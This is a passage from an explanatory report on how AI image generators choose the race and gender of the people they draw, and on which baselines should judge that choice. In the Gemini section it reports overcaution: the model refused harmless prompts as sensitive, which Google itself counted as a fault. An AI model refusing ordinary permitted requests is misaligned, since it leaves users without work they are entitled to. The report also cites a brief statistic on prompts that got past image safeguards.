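Black people are overrepresented relative to one census, severely underrepresented relative to another, and apparently represented in proportion to Brazil's. But the Brazilian figure covers only people who chose the category *preta* (black). Another 45.3% chose *parda* (brown or mixed), a category DeepFace doesn't have. If a researcher counted both groups as Black, Flux's ratio would drop from 0.98 to 0.18. The mismatch with South Africa is unsurprising because the advertising messages are mostly American and British, but a South African advertiser who typed the same messages would get the same default.

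### Defining bias one way and testing it another

Some studies use two standards without comparing them. Weinmann and colleagues define bias in representation as showing a group less often than it occurs in the real world, but they test each generator's pictures of "a person" against a 50/50 split. For gender the mismatch matters little, because about half of all people are women. The real-world share is less clear for "a competent person", since no census measures competence. For race, a study that defined bias by population shares but tested against equal shares would get results that contradicted its own definition.

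The 50/50 test also missed the effect of the word "competent" in their data. Midjourney drew 84% women for "a person" but half that, 42%, for "a competent person". The 42% was not significantly different from an even split, partly because 64 pictures are too few to reliably detect a gap of eight points. A comparison with the generator's own neutral output easily detects the drop.

Researchers seem to choose a standard based on which data exist. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) review the field in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*. They found that researchers who study occupations often use labour statistics, while those who study other subjects tend to use 50/50 because they have no such statistics. They write that researchers "rarely justified explicitly" the standards they applied. Two studies can therefore mean different things by "gender bias",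 so counting how many studies found it could mislead.

### What each baseline can detect

A comparison with past advertisements can detect whether a generator exaggerates a genre's demographic patterns, but not whether it shares an imbalance with those advertisements. In beauty advertising, for example, women were 65% of the people in PittAd's advertisements, 67% in Flux's and 42% in DALL-E 3's. Flux nearly matches the real advertisements, while DALL-E 3 falls well short of them. Measured against parity, DALL-E 3 is closer, at 8 points away compared with Flux's 17. Flux's figure could come from as few as three people, so the ranking itself means little.

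A census or labour baseline detects differences between the generated images and the population, whether the generator introduced them or picked them up from advertising. It works only where data on the relevant population exist, and it will pass a generator that shows 9% women among pilots if that matches the workforce. A parity baseline needs no population data, so researchers can apply it to any prompt. It detects every imbalance, including those that match the population, but does not show where they came from.

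Researchers can get more from these baselines by using them together, because the gaps add up:

gap from parity = gap from the advertisements + the advertisements' own gap from parity

The share of women in PittAd's advertisements was 14 points below parity. DALL-E 3's share was 25 points below parity and 11 points below the advertisements. With plain prompts, AuraFlow's share was 34 points below parity and 20 points below the advertisements. Flux's share was 9 points below parity but 5 points above the advertisements.

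The split is only as reliable as the advertising baseline. Replacing PittAd with the 2021 Cannes films, in which women were 47.6% of the characters, would attribute 2 points of DALL-E 3's 25-point shortfall to the advertisements and the other 23 to the generator.

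## What targets have developers, advertisers and governments set?

Like researchers, the companies that build image generators, the bodies that police advertising and the governments that buy AI have set targets for generated pictures, but almost none of these targets are numerical.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's earliest target was for a model trained on filtered pictures to be no more biased than one trained on unfiltered pictures. It set this target when it corrected for filters that had removed too many pictures of women, and it left the biases in the original pictures for later research. A model that drew mostly men as chief executives could meet that target, as long as the filters hadn't increased the share of men.

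In July 2022, OpenAI set a more ambitious aim of producing pictures that "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a new technique for prompts that mention a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked. The only result it gave was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

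That result is hard to use. OpenAI published neither of the two rates behind it, so it could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also measures whether users noticed variety, not whether the images matched the world's population. A group of ten firefighters, five of them white, would look diverse to most people, but it wouldn't match a world where more than half of people live in East, South and Southeast Asia. The world's population is also an odd baseline for this prompt, since half of all people are women but few firefighters are.

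OpenAI wrote that it had "consciously chosen" to have DALL·E 3 show more diverse groups when the prompt left their make-up open. By October 2023 it no longer gave the world's population as its aim, and it admitted that the result might not match the population of any particular culture or region. OpenAI was applying an ideal standard, though it never defined the ideal.

OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 partly by examining prompts rather than images, checking whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and in what mix. The scores have no unit and are useful only for comparison with each other. ChatGPT scored 60.8 with its original instructions and 64.0 with instructions tuned for diversity. Also running the prompt through a second language model raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because it was simpler and faster.

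The fullest test came in March 2025, when OpenAI compared GPT-4o's images with DALL·E 3's, running each prompt 20 times. Besides the overall shares, it reported the percentage of prompts that produced more than one gender or race in the 20 tries. It also reported Shannon entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone falls in one category and 1 means equal shares. The table gives the results for prompts about one person.

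| Prompts about one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian or Indian | 7% | 4% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy, race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o was more varied on every summary measure, but most of the change in race was a shift from white to Black, and the Asian share fell. The 2022 target was to match the world's population, of which Asian people are the largest part, so the newer model was further from the target for that group.

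Women made up 21% of the people GPT-4o generated, but their share varied widely between prompts. If every prompt had produced the same 21% share, the entropy would have been 0.74. The published figure is 0.27, presumably an average over prompts, so most prompts must have produced nearly all men or nearly all women. Consistent with this, 54% of the prompts gave the same gender 20 times in a row.

OpenAI declined to name a correct balance, but its measures lean towards parity. It planned to track progress by increases in both measures, one of which, entropy, is highest when every group has an equal share. The company didn't expect to reach that extreme, but raising entropy moves the images closer to parity, even for occupations whose workforce is far from it. OpenAI also described a different eventual goal, in which the people depicted would depend on where the user lives. That sounds like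 a population standard that varies by place, and OpenAI gave no figures for it.

### Google and the Gemini suspension

Google gave its Gemini app the ability to draw people in early February 2024 and suspended the feature within three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. On the day of the suspension, Morris (2024) wrote in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke".

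A day later, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the senior vice president in charge of Google's search and advertising businesses blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning didn't allow for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts as sensitive. The tuning caused the Viking pictures, and the refusals were at least part of the reason white people were missing.

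Raghavan also said that what Gemini should produce depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably wants a range of people, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google's target for open prompts is loose, because Raghavan gave no number for "a range". A generator could meet it with women in one of twenty pictures or in ten of them.

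Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. It restored the feature in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users.

In its 2025 card, OpenAI tested historical accuracy with prompts about groups it considered demographically uniform, such as "The founding fathers", and measured how often the people pictured had the expected traits. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. OpenAI didn't state how many prompts it used, so readers can't judge how reliable the difference is. OpenAI wants the model to draw a historically inaccurate picture if a user explicitly asks for one.

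Variety counts as success in one of OpenAI's tests and as failure in the other, so the result depends heavily on which list a prompt belongs to. The founding fathers and "a doctor" are easy to place, but "a family in the 1950s with their new car", which an agency might well write for a carmaker's anniversary, is harder. American families of the 1950s were not all white, while the families in American car advertisements almost always were. Drawing families of different races would therefore match the population of the time better but its advertising less well, and neither company has published a rule for such a case.

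### How easily a correction overshoots

The public couldn't see how Google's tuning went wrong, but researchers can reproduce a similar effect with ordinary prompts. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) gave five generators plain prompts for five occupations, such as "A CEO in an office", and then the same prompts with explicit instructions to be diverse. Each generator made ten pictures per prompt, about 500 in all, and at least two people labelled each picture. The white shares below exclude the few faces labelled as anything other than Asian, Black or white.

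| Generator and occupation | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, plain prompt | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, CEO | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Flux, CEO | 56% | 33% | 100% | 60% |
| Average of all 25 combinations | 52% | 75% | 56% | 15% |

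Averages calculated from the published figures went from half women with plain prompts to three quarters with the diversity instructions, and from more than half white people to about one in seven. The pictures for a given prompt hardly became more mixed by gender. With plain prompts, 15 of the 25 combinations of generator and occupation produced only men or only women. With the diversity instructions, 13 produced only women and none produced only men. The number of combinations that produced people of only one race fell from nine to five.

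This probably happens because diversity is a property of a set of pictures, while the generator draws one picture at a time. It can't show a mixture when asked for a diverse CEO, so it draws someone other than the usual white man each time. A system that chose a gender and an ethnicity at random for each request, in fixed proportions, wouldn't have this problem. But someone would have to set the proportions, and the companies have avoided publishing that decision.

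With only ten pictures per combination, even ten women out of ten is compatible with a true share as low as 72%, so the averages are more reliable than any single row above them. The results for DALL·E 3 are also strange. With plain prompts, Raza and colleagues found that 80% of its CEOs and all of its nurses looked Asian, while OpenAI's own test found 90% white people across its prompts. OpenAI's service may have rewritten the plain prompts before generating the images, in which case the comparison for that model is between two kinds of diversity instruction.

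### What the companies publish in 2026

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, contains no test of who appears in the pictures or of historical accuracy. The September card for version 2.5 also lacks these tests, so a user who wants to know how often that model draws a woman when asked for a doctor has to run the test. The September card instead reports how often prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures got one past the safeguards (1.09% for the stronger of the two new models), with separate figures for sexual content, hate, violence and six other categories.

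According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI was due to retire DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026. Those are the two models with the most detailed public account of how the company handled open prompts. The scale of image generation has meanwhile grown, and OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) reports that people create 4 billion pictures a week with its services.

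Google's published scores have a similar emphasis. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*, which covers Nano Banana 2, reports text-to-image scores for overall preference, visual quality and the factual accuracy of infographics. The model scored 1,074 for infographic accuracy on its own and 1,114 when it could reason first and search the web for text and images. OpenAI's Images 2.0 has a comparable mode that searches before generating an image. Searching should help with a request for a particular regiment or royal court, because the answer can be looked up, but it can't determine who should be driving in a new-car advertisement.

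The known evidence on how the 2026 models treat open prompts comes from outside researchers, and it suggests that the 2025 pattern has lasted. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4o drew a smaller share of men when the prompt described a group (56%) than when it described one person. GPT Image 2 showed the same kind of difference in Entezami and colleagues' pictures for software courses.

### Advertisers

Britain has set a different kind of target, a binding rule on gender in advertising. Since June 2019 its advertising codes have barred gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry-funded regulator, enforces the codes. The accompanying guidance gives examples of people failing at a task because of their gender, such as a woman who can't park a car or a man who can't change a nappy. Advertisers may still show women shopping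 and men doing repairs at home.

The first two advertisements to break the rule were commercials for a Volkswagen car and Philadelphia cream cheese. In August 2019 the regulator banned the Volkswagen commercial, which showed male astronauts and a male para-athlete doing a long jump, and then a woman sitting on a bench beside a pram. Volkswagen argued that caring for a newborn was a challenge like the others. The regulator objected to the contrast between men doing extraordinary things and women who were passive or looking after a child. In the Philadelphia commercial, two new fathers were distracted by their lunch and let their babies ride away on a restaurant's conveyor belt.

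Both rulings concern portrayal. The rule sets no target for how many women should appear, and the regulator judges one advertisement at a time. A carmaker could generate fifty pictures of "a person driving a new car", get fifty men, and publish them all without obviously breaking the rule, because no single picture would portray women harmfully. The rule also covers the finished advertisement however the advertiser made it, so a generated picture that puts the woman beside the pram gets no exemption. Evidence of compliance comes mainly from published rulings, which show what a breach looks like but not how common breaches are.

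The Unstereotype Alliance is a voluntary initiative that UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, launched in 2017 with large advertisers and technology companies, including Unilever and Google. Its guidance asks marketers to consider who is in an advertisement, whose point of view it takes, and whether its characters have any depth. The alliance's target is an ideal, advertising without stereotypes, and its guidance sets no quota. Marketers can ask the same questions about AI-generated images, though a picture of a lone driver offers little evidence of point of view or depth of character.

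### The United States government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One reason it gave was that an AI model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The order didn't name Google, but the examples recall the Gemini episode. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy when users want facts, and their developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

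For historical prompts, the order's target is accuracy, much like Raghavan's. It sets no target for "a person driving a new car", because no fact determines who the driver should be. The order would apply to a hidden instruction to diversify the driver, such as the one OpenAI once gave ChatGPT, if an agency regarded the instruction as an ideological judgment, and disclosing it might then be enough to comply. A ban on deliberate choices is harder to apply to a default that a model learned from its training pictures, however lopsided that default is.

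It is also unclear how far the order applies to image generators. It defines a large language model by its ability to answer in natural language, which covers ChatGPT and Gemini but not a program that only generates images. The order left the White House budget office to set out when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

The budget office's December 2025 guidance requires agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and system cards. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a demographic share or a minimum score for historical accuracy, and OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no figure for either measure.

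## Should outputs match the population, the advertising record or an ideal?

Every image generator has a demographic default for a prompt such as "a person driving a new car", but hardly anyone who controls one has published a target. Researchers and campaigners were arguing about who should appear in advertisements long before image generators existed. Some would match the present population, others would aim for an ideal, and few defend matching the advertising record. Mucher and her colleagues at the University of Virginia would measure the output and let the school or company that uses the generator choose the target.

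### Matching the present population

Matching the population is the real-world standard, which Roßner and Eisend used for ethnic minorities because it is easier to quantify and apply than an ideal, particularly over time. A statistics office publishes each group's share of the population and updates it as the population changes, so researchers with opposite politics will calculate the same ratio. Minorities' share of the people in Western advertisements rose for decades, and only a comparison with the population raised the possibility that advertisers' casting habits hadn't changed.

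Many viewers seem to want accuracy too. Erasmus School of Economics reports that only 16% of women and 7% of men feel that television advertisements represent their gender accurately. Richter and colleagues found that users of generative AI prefer real gender proportions to idealised ones. Accuracy would also improve on some generators' output. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives, so matching the workforce would have meant drawing more women.

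The usual objection to matching the population is that it preserves whatever exclusion exists today. Roßner and Eisend draw on social role theory, which holds that people who often see a group in certain roles conclude that those roles suit the group. Women hold 9% of American pilot jobs, so a generator that drew nine women among every hundred pilots would be accurate, but it would also give viewers another reason to think flying is men's work. Defenders of matching can reply that the share in the pictures will rise as more women become pilots, and that showing equal numbers would hide the shortage from people who might want to fix it. The first reply assumes that pictures have little influence on who becomes a pilot, which is disputed.

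Matching the population also requires choosing which population to match. For a picture of someone driving a new car, it could be the residents of the user's country, people with a driving licence, people who buy new cars, or the people who will see the picture. Sometimes the choice doesn't change the conclusion. Think with Google compared Super Bowl advertisements with both the American audience, almost half of it women, and the American population, slightly more than half. Male characters outnumbered female ones, so women were underrepresented by either standard. For a gardening magazine or a video game, the audience could be very different from the general population. For specialist media, Eisend advises comparing the ages of people in advertisements with those of the target audience instead of the whole country. A general-purpose generator has no target audience, and its developer seldom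 knows where a picture will appear.

Eisend treats the population standard as a measuring tool. In his view, requiring advertisers to match the population would be a strong demand on businesses that are free to address whomever they like, so a low representation ratio is not evidence that an advertiser did anything wrong.

### Matching the advertising record

Nobody in this literature seems to defend the advertising record as a general target. Even Aghazadeh and Kovashka, who compared generators with real advertisements, call an equal split between men and women the ideal. They used the record to measure differences, which does not require approving of the industry's casting.

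The case for matching the advertising record is much stronger when a user asks for a particular period and medium. Suppose a history teacher wants an American magazine advertisement for a family car from 1956. Advertisers of the time left Black people out almost entirely, as Kassarjian's counts showed. If a generator matched the population of 1956 and drew Black families in a tenth of such pictures, it would hide that exclusion from pupils. Matching the record would serve critics of the old advertisements at least as well as admirers. OpenAI and Google both aim for historical accuracy in such requests.

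There is also a commercial argument for matching the advertising record. Tsichla (2020), in *The Changing Roles of Gender in Advertising*, reviews research in which advertisers value stereotypes because they are clear, concise and quick to understand. She also describes a more cynical view that if stereotypes didn't sell, companies would have stopped using them or lost out to competitors with better advertisements. On this view, past casting reflects decades of knowledge about what works, and a generator that departs from it gives advertisers worse pictures.

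The evidence for that knowledge is weak. Besides marketers' mistaken beliefs about who buys what, Bellet and Pocchiari found that brands with at least one female founder relied less on stereotyped portrayals of men, while larger companies and those selling mostly to men relied on stereotypes more. Casting therefore depends partly on who runs the company. In twelve experiments, Akestam (2017) found that non-stereotyped portrayals of gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation could improve both people's social responses and their view of the brand, so the commercial argument doesn't always favour stereotyped casting.

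### Aiming for an ideal

Eisend's other standard is how the world ought to be. For representation, Roßner and Eisend give the example of showing every ethnic group regardless of its size. For portrayal, the standard means showing groups in similar ways. For example, if young people appear with friends in 40% of their advertisements, old people should appear with friends in 40% of theirs.

Many campaigners favour an ideal, though they seldom state it as a number. In a study of Chinese advertising published by UN Women (2025), Amakobe Sande of UNICEF asks the industry "to depict an equal and inclusive world". The Geena Davis Institute recommends that marketers show women and girls as intelligent, strong and persevering rather than just attractive, thin and domestic. It also wants advertising guidelines to include benchmarks for equitable representation. One reason, according to Think with Google,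 is that children who mostly see men in the boardroom and women in the kitchen learn that women and girls are worth less.

In the undergraduate thesis *Defining and Designing an Ethical Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2024) extends the argument to image generators. He argues that presenting one demographic group as the normal holders of power hurts women and people of colour, so developers have a moral obligation to make their images more representative. He doesn't expect regulation to achieve this, because American law protects advertisers' speech.

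The argument for an ideal fits advertising well, because people don't expect advertisements to be accurate in other respects. Kitchens in advertisements are sunnier and tidier than real ones, and the roads are clear of traffic. An advertiser who idealises everything else can't easily defend its casting as an accurate record of society.

Critics of the ideal standard reply that it can misdescribe people's lives. Eisend asks why advertisements should show older people with friends as often as younger people if older people spend more of their time with family. The objection is more serious for depictions of work. If a generator drew as many women as men among pilots, a viewer might conclude that the profession was already gender-balanced.

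It is also unclear who should choose the ideal. Even a rule of equal shares depends on a list of categories. In experiments on advertisements and magazine covers, AlDahoul and colleagues used four racial groups in their inclusive sets, so white people made up 25% of those pictures. Three of the same researchers also tested generated faces, with one picture from each of six groups, so the white share was about 17%. Neither figure is wrong, but a developer aiming for equal shares would have to choose between them. The Geena Davis Institute asks the bodies that govern advertising in India to set benchmarks, which would give the decision to an identifiable authority but wouldn't make it easier.

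### Measuring and leaving the choice open

Mucher and colleagues open their paper with a third grader who asks her school's AI for "a lawyer", gets a white man six times in a row, and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and they later ask whether the generator's pictures should match that figure or show a future with more equal representation, but decline to answer. Schools might reasonably want pictures that match their own district or pictures that give children something to aim for, and an audit should supply the measurements that let them choose.

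If a generator matched the legal profession exactly, a child who asked for six pictures of lawyers would still have a 74% chance of seeing no Black lawyer. She would need 59 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the generator instead showed the four main groups in the study equally often, the chance of seeing no Black lawyer in six pictures would fall to 18%. Because a child sees only a few pictures, an accurate generator could give a Black child much the same impression as a biased one.

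Part of the team's case rests on US law. In its 2023 decision on university admissions, the Supreme Court called balancing people by race to match the surrounding community "patently unconstitutional". A public body that made AI companies meet demographic targets might also be forcing them to express a message, which the constitution allows only for a compelling reason and under narrow rules. Courts have been more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose facts about how their systems work. An audit that reports demographic shares without requiring any particular share is therefore legally safer.

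The point about forced speech matters more here than the admissions ruling, which concerned real people competing for places. As Mucher and colleagues note, the ruling's prohibition covers classifying people to distribute benefits or burdens, and a generated lawyer receives neither. Moreover, both limits apply to governments, and a company that chose its own target would not be acting under compulsion.

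Leaving the choice open has a practical weakness, because a generator has to draw somebody before any institution has expressed a preference. Most users will never see an audit and will get whatever the developer's default produces. The audit also isn't entirely neutral. Mucher and colleagues say that there is "no standard benchmark for reality", but the distances they measure still depend on the American census figures they chose as a reference. They also define bias to include patterns that only reflect power imbalances, so drawing 5% Black lawyers could count as biased even though it matches the profession. Still, publishing the output shares next to the reference figures lets readers who prefer another reference recalculate the differences, which they couldn't do from a single fairness score.

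### Does advertising reflect society or shape it?

Much of the disagreement between realists and idealists depends on whether pictures change what people think. If advertising only reflects existing attitudes, an idealised generator would do little good and a stereotyped one little harm. But if advertising also shapes attitudes, a developer who chooses a default is making a social policy decision, though a small one.

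In *The Distorted Mirror* (1986), Richard Pollay surveyed what scholars in the humanities and social sciences had written about advertising's cultural effects. He argued that advertisers choose whichever of a society's values they believe will sell best. Advertising can therefore give a distorted picture even if it shows only things people really value, because it repeats some values constantly and leaves others out.

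Morris Holbrook defended advertising a year later. Tsichla calls the two sides the "mirror" and "mold" arguments. According to the mirror argument, advertising reflects values that already prevail, and its own effect is insignificant because so many other forces influence a society. The mold argument draws on cultivation theory, the idea that people who repeatedly see the same things in the media gradually come to see the world that way. Women and men then compare themselves with the stereotypes and adjust their behaviour to match.

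Eisend's 2010 meta-analysis tested the two arguments against each other with data from 28 countries, covering 1971 to 2005. He compared the degree of stereotyping with changes in women's position and in social values, using a statistical model with one equation for each direction of influence, estimated together. Stereotyping in advertisements depended on earlier changes in society, and he found no support for influence in the other direction. According to Tsichla, the analysis also showed that portrayals of women lagged behind the roles women actually had.

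This is the most direct test of the question, and it supports the view that advertising mirrors society. But national measures of women's position change slowly and for many reasons, so they would probably miss an effect on what individual viewers believe about nurses or car drivers. The data also end before most people had seen advertisements on a phone.

Other evidence doesn't fit the view that advertising simply mirrors society. Pollay and Gallagher's *Advertising and cultural values* found that advertisements displayed nearly the same profile of values over time and across media. That profile correlated only weakly with the values of the general population, and just as weakly with those of heavy media users. The second result also counts against the argument that advertising molds values, since advertising should have changed heavy media users most. A study that coded 1,755 television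 advertisements from 13 countries in May 2014 found gender stereotypes in every country, and the degree of stereotyping was unrelated to how equal men and women were there. If advertising mirrored national conditions, the more equal countries should have had less stereotyped commercials.

Advertising can also reflect false beliefs. Bellet and Pocchiari, for example, found that mistaken ideas about customers influenced casting in American commercials. A seminar abstract for Bellet's study (VU Amsterdam, 2026) describes advertising as both reflecting and shaping shared beliefs about gender, and Tsichla also places the truth somewhere between these two views.

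Even if generators should only reflect society as it is, today's defaults would not be harmless. If advertising lags behind society, a generator trained partly on old advertisements probably lags further. A generator that draws men 90% of the time for some ordinary prompt doesn't match any current society, so it can't be defended as a reflection of one.

### What eight pictures can change

AlDahoul and colleagues tested the mold argument directly by showing people pictures and asking them questions immediately afterwards. They ran three preregistered experiments with 600 Americans each, using magazine covers and film posters, and two more on advertisements. In each, about 200 people saw a stereotyped set of eight pictures, about 200 saw a more inclusive set, and a baseline group of about 200 saw no pictures.

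The table shows the average answers in four of the experiments, all on a scale from 0 to 100%. The stereotyped sets showed only white people, except in the bank advertisements, where they showed only men. Among the inclusive sets, the cover and watch sets had two pictures for each of four racial groups, the poster set had a racially diverse cast, and half the people in the bank set were women. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw nothing.

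| Pictures | Participants' estimate | No pictures | Stereotyped set | Inclusive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vogue* covers | Americans who associate words such as "beautiful" and "classy" with Asian people | 39.9 | 38.4 | 48.8* |
| | with Black people | 40.8 | 40.6 | 43.5 |
| | with Latino people | 40.1 | 41.2 | 45.3* |
| | with white people | 55.7 | 64.1* | 63.9* |
| Film posters | Asian employees in a leading role | 29.1 | 19.5* | 28.5 |
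| | Black employees in a leading role | 25.0 | 20.3* | 29.1* |
| | Latino employees in a leading role | 18.7 | 15.8* | 23.0* |
| | White employees in a leading role | 60.4 | 66.4* | 59.7 |
| Watch advertisements | Asian households earning over $500,000 | 19.9 | 15.5* | 21.5 |
| | Black households earning over $500,000 | 10.9 | 9.9* | 13.7 |
| | Latino households earning over $500,000 | 10.0 | 9.9* | 13.1 |
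| | White households earning over $500,000 | 22.7 | 19.7* | 23.5 |
| Bank advertisements | Men among bank employees | 65.9 | 68.8 | 61.1* |

The film poster results give the clearest support for the mold argument. After seeing eight posters with white leads, people guessed that every minority made up a smaller share of employees and white people a larger one. After seeing the diverse posters, they guessed about four points higher for Black and Latino employees than the group that saw no posters, but their guesses for Asian employees barely changed.

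The diverse magazine covers left a smaller gap between white people and the three minority groups than the all-white covers did, but not a smaller one than showing no covers. The gap was 15 points with no covers, 18 after the diverse covers and 24 after the all-white ones. The diverse covers raised the average for the minority groups from about 40 to 46, but they raised the figure for white people more, from 56 to 64. Participants reported what they thought other Americans associated with each group, so the results don't directly measure their own opinions.

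The two advertising experiments gave mixed results. The inclusive watch advertisements had no significant effect for any group. The all-white ones lowered estimates of wealth for every group, including white households, which is hard to explain as a racial stereotype. The bank advertisements worked more as expected. Those showing equal numbers of women and men lowered the estimated share of men in banking by 4.8 points. The all-male ones raised it by 2.9 points, though that increase could have been chance.

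Some of these effects may come from the procedure. In the poster experiment, participants had to name the race of the leading actor in each of the eight posters before they answered questions about race at work, so many could probably guess what the study was about. The group that saw no pictures skipped all of this and finished in about one minute instead of five to ten. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which need less evidence to count a difference as significant. Participants answered within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until the next day. AlDahoul and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only short-term shifts, and they rely on cultivation theory for the idea that the effects of repeated exposure would add up.

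Three members of that team compared pictures from SDXL with those from SDXL-Inc, a more inclusive version, in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024). In one study, the SDXL pictures showed only white people, while the inclusive set had one picture for each of six races. In another, the SDXL pictures showed only men, while half of the inclusive set showed women. Two further studies tested whether people see a group as all alike. Participants saw either uniform pictures, in which Middle Eastern men all had beards or Middle Eastern women all wore head coverings, or more varied pictures of the same group.

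To check whether the label mattered, the researchers told some participants that the pictures came from AI and others that an artist had made them. In all four studies, people who saw the inclusive pictures gave less biased answers than people who saw no generated pictures.

These experiments and Eisend's test can both be right, since eight pictures may change what someone guesses a few minutes later without changing a country over thirty years. The experiments are stronger evidence about cause because the researchers randomly assigned what people saw, while Eisend's data better reflect the scale on which advertising operates. A developer choosing a default would want to know the effect of exposure between these two scales, such as a child seeing a few generated pictures every school day for a year, but neither kind of study covers it.

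The experiments also do not show which target is best. They compared uniform sets with sets that had equal shares, but no set matched the American population or workforce. They are evidence against showing only white people or only men, which supporters of the population standard and of an ideal both oppose. To decide between those two, somebody would need to show one group of participants pictures in which 5% of the lawyers are Black, and another group pictures in which 25% are. Eight pictures would not be enough, because 5% of eight is less than one person.

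How the researchers measure bias would also matter. The inclusive bank advertisements moved the average guess from 66% men to 61%. That made guesses more accurate if the true share is about half, but less accurate if it is about 66%. A campaigner might welcome the change in either case, but someone who wanted pictures to be truthful would need to know the true share first.

### What an undated prompt asks for

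Part of the argument is about what users mean. Mucher and colleagues used prompts with no date and compared the results with recent census figures, which treats the prompts as requests about the present. That seems right, since someone who wanted a lawyer from 1920 would presumably say so.

An undated prompt for a lawyer has at least two sensible readings. The user may want a typical lawyer, or may be happy with any lawyer. If every user wants a typical one, the generator should draw the most common kind of lawyer each time. Each picture will be plausible, but the whole set will show one kind of person. If any lawyer will do, the generator can pick at random, and the set will reflect the distribution it picks from. A default that no individual user would complain about can therefore look badly skewed in an audit, because auditors look at whole sets of pictures.

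The typical reading is stronger for some details than for others. A picture of a lawyer has to be recognisable, but a suit, a desk and some files are enough for that, whatever the lawyer's race. This weakens the advertisers' argument that stereotypes make a message quick to understand, because in most advertisements the product and the setting already do that. Viewers can tell that someone behind a steering wheel is driving, whether or not that person is a man.

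A date in a prompt affects which baseline is appropriate but doesn't settle the choice. "A lawyer in 1950" is a request about the profession in that year, so the employment figures for 1950 are a sensible guide. "A 1950 magazine advertisement for a new car" is a request for advertising, so that year's advertising record is a better guide than its population. With "A poster for our new car in the style of a 1950 advertisement", the client probably wants the chrome, the lettering and the pastel colours, and would be unpleasantly surprised if the generator also reproduced the industry's exclusion of Black customers. Here the date applies to the design, and the people should follow whatever rule the generator uses for undated prompts.

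When a prompt names the medium but no date, as in "a magazine advertisement for a new car", the generator need not match the record of recent advertisements. An advertiser who types this wants a new advertisement, and a human art director with the same brief wouldn't be bound by last year's casting. Comparing outputs with the recent record can show whether the generator departs from current practice, but it gives no reason to follow that practice.

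The advertising record therefore seems a reasonable target only for requests to reproduce advertising from a stated time. For undated prompts, which are much more common, the choice is between a population and an ideal. Researchers could test how well generators' outputs distinguish reproducing an old advertisement from imitating its design by running the same advertising brief without a date, with a date, and with the date applied only to the style. A good generator would change its casting for the reproduction but not for the imitation.

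### Equal numbers and unequal roles

The most-watched Indian advertisements of 2019 had equal numbers of male and female characters. According to the Geena Davis Institute, the men were still twice as likely to have a paid occupation, be working, be leaders and make decisions about their own future, and nearly twice as likely to be funny. The women were more likely to be married, look after others and make household decisions. Counting male and female characters alone would not have revealed these differences.

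Improving how men and women are portrayed doesn't automatically balance their numbers either. *Gender stereotypes in original digital video advertising* examined 324 online videos and found no significant link between gender and any of ten attributes, including role, age, credibility and setting, but the central figure was more often a man. The study used a judgment sample of award-winning videos, so the result may not hold for ordinary advertisements.

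Stereotypes can also change form without disappearing. Tsichla describes studies in which housewives and dependent women became less common in advertisements while women shown purely as decoration became more common. She lists four parts of a gender stereotype: personality traits, physical characteristics, roles and occupations. A developer could correct the occupations, which are the easiest to check, and still leave women looking younger or more passive than the men beside them.

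Experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that the number of women shown matters, as well as how they are portrayed. Two of the experiments came close to testing these separately. In one, the sets of bank advertisements differed mainly in how many women appeared, and that was enough to change people's estimates of who works in banks. In the other, every poster featured actresses, and the sets differed in whether the women wore revealing clothes. Participants rated their agreement that women in the media get work for their looks, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.45 for people who saw no posters and 1.80 for those who saw the revealing ones. People who saw the less revealing posters averaged 1.36, which was not significantly different from seeing none.

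Numbers and portrayal therefore each seem to have some effect, at least for a few minutes, so a target for only one of them leaves part of the problem unaddressed. Population statistics on portrayal don't exist, so even a developer who prefers realism needs some kind of ideal for it. The simplest is Eisend's, that the generator should show different groups in similar ways. Under this ideal, women and men shown driving should smile or look away from the road about equally often, but nobody has to decide how often that should be.
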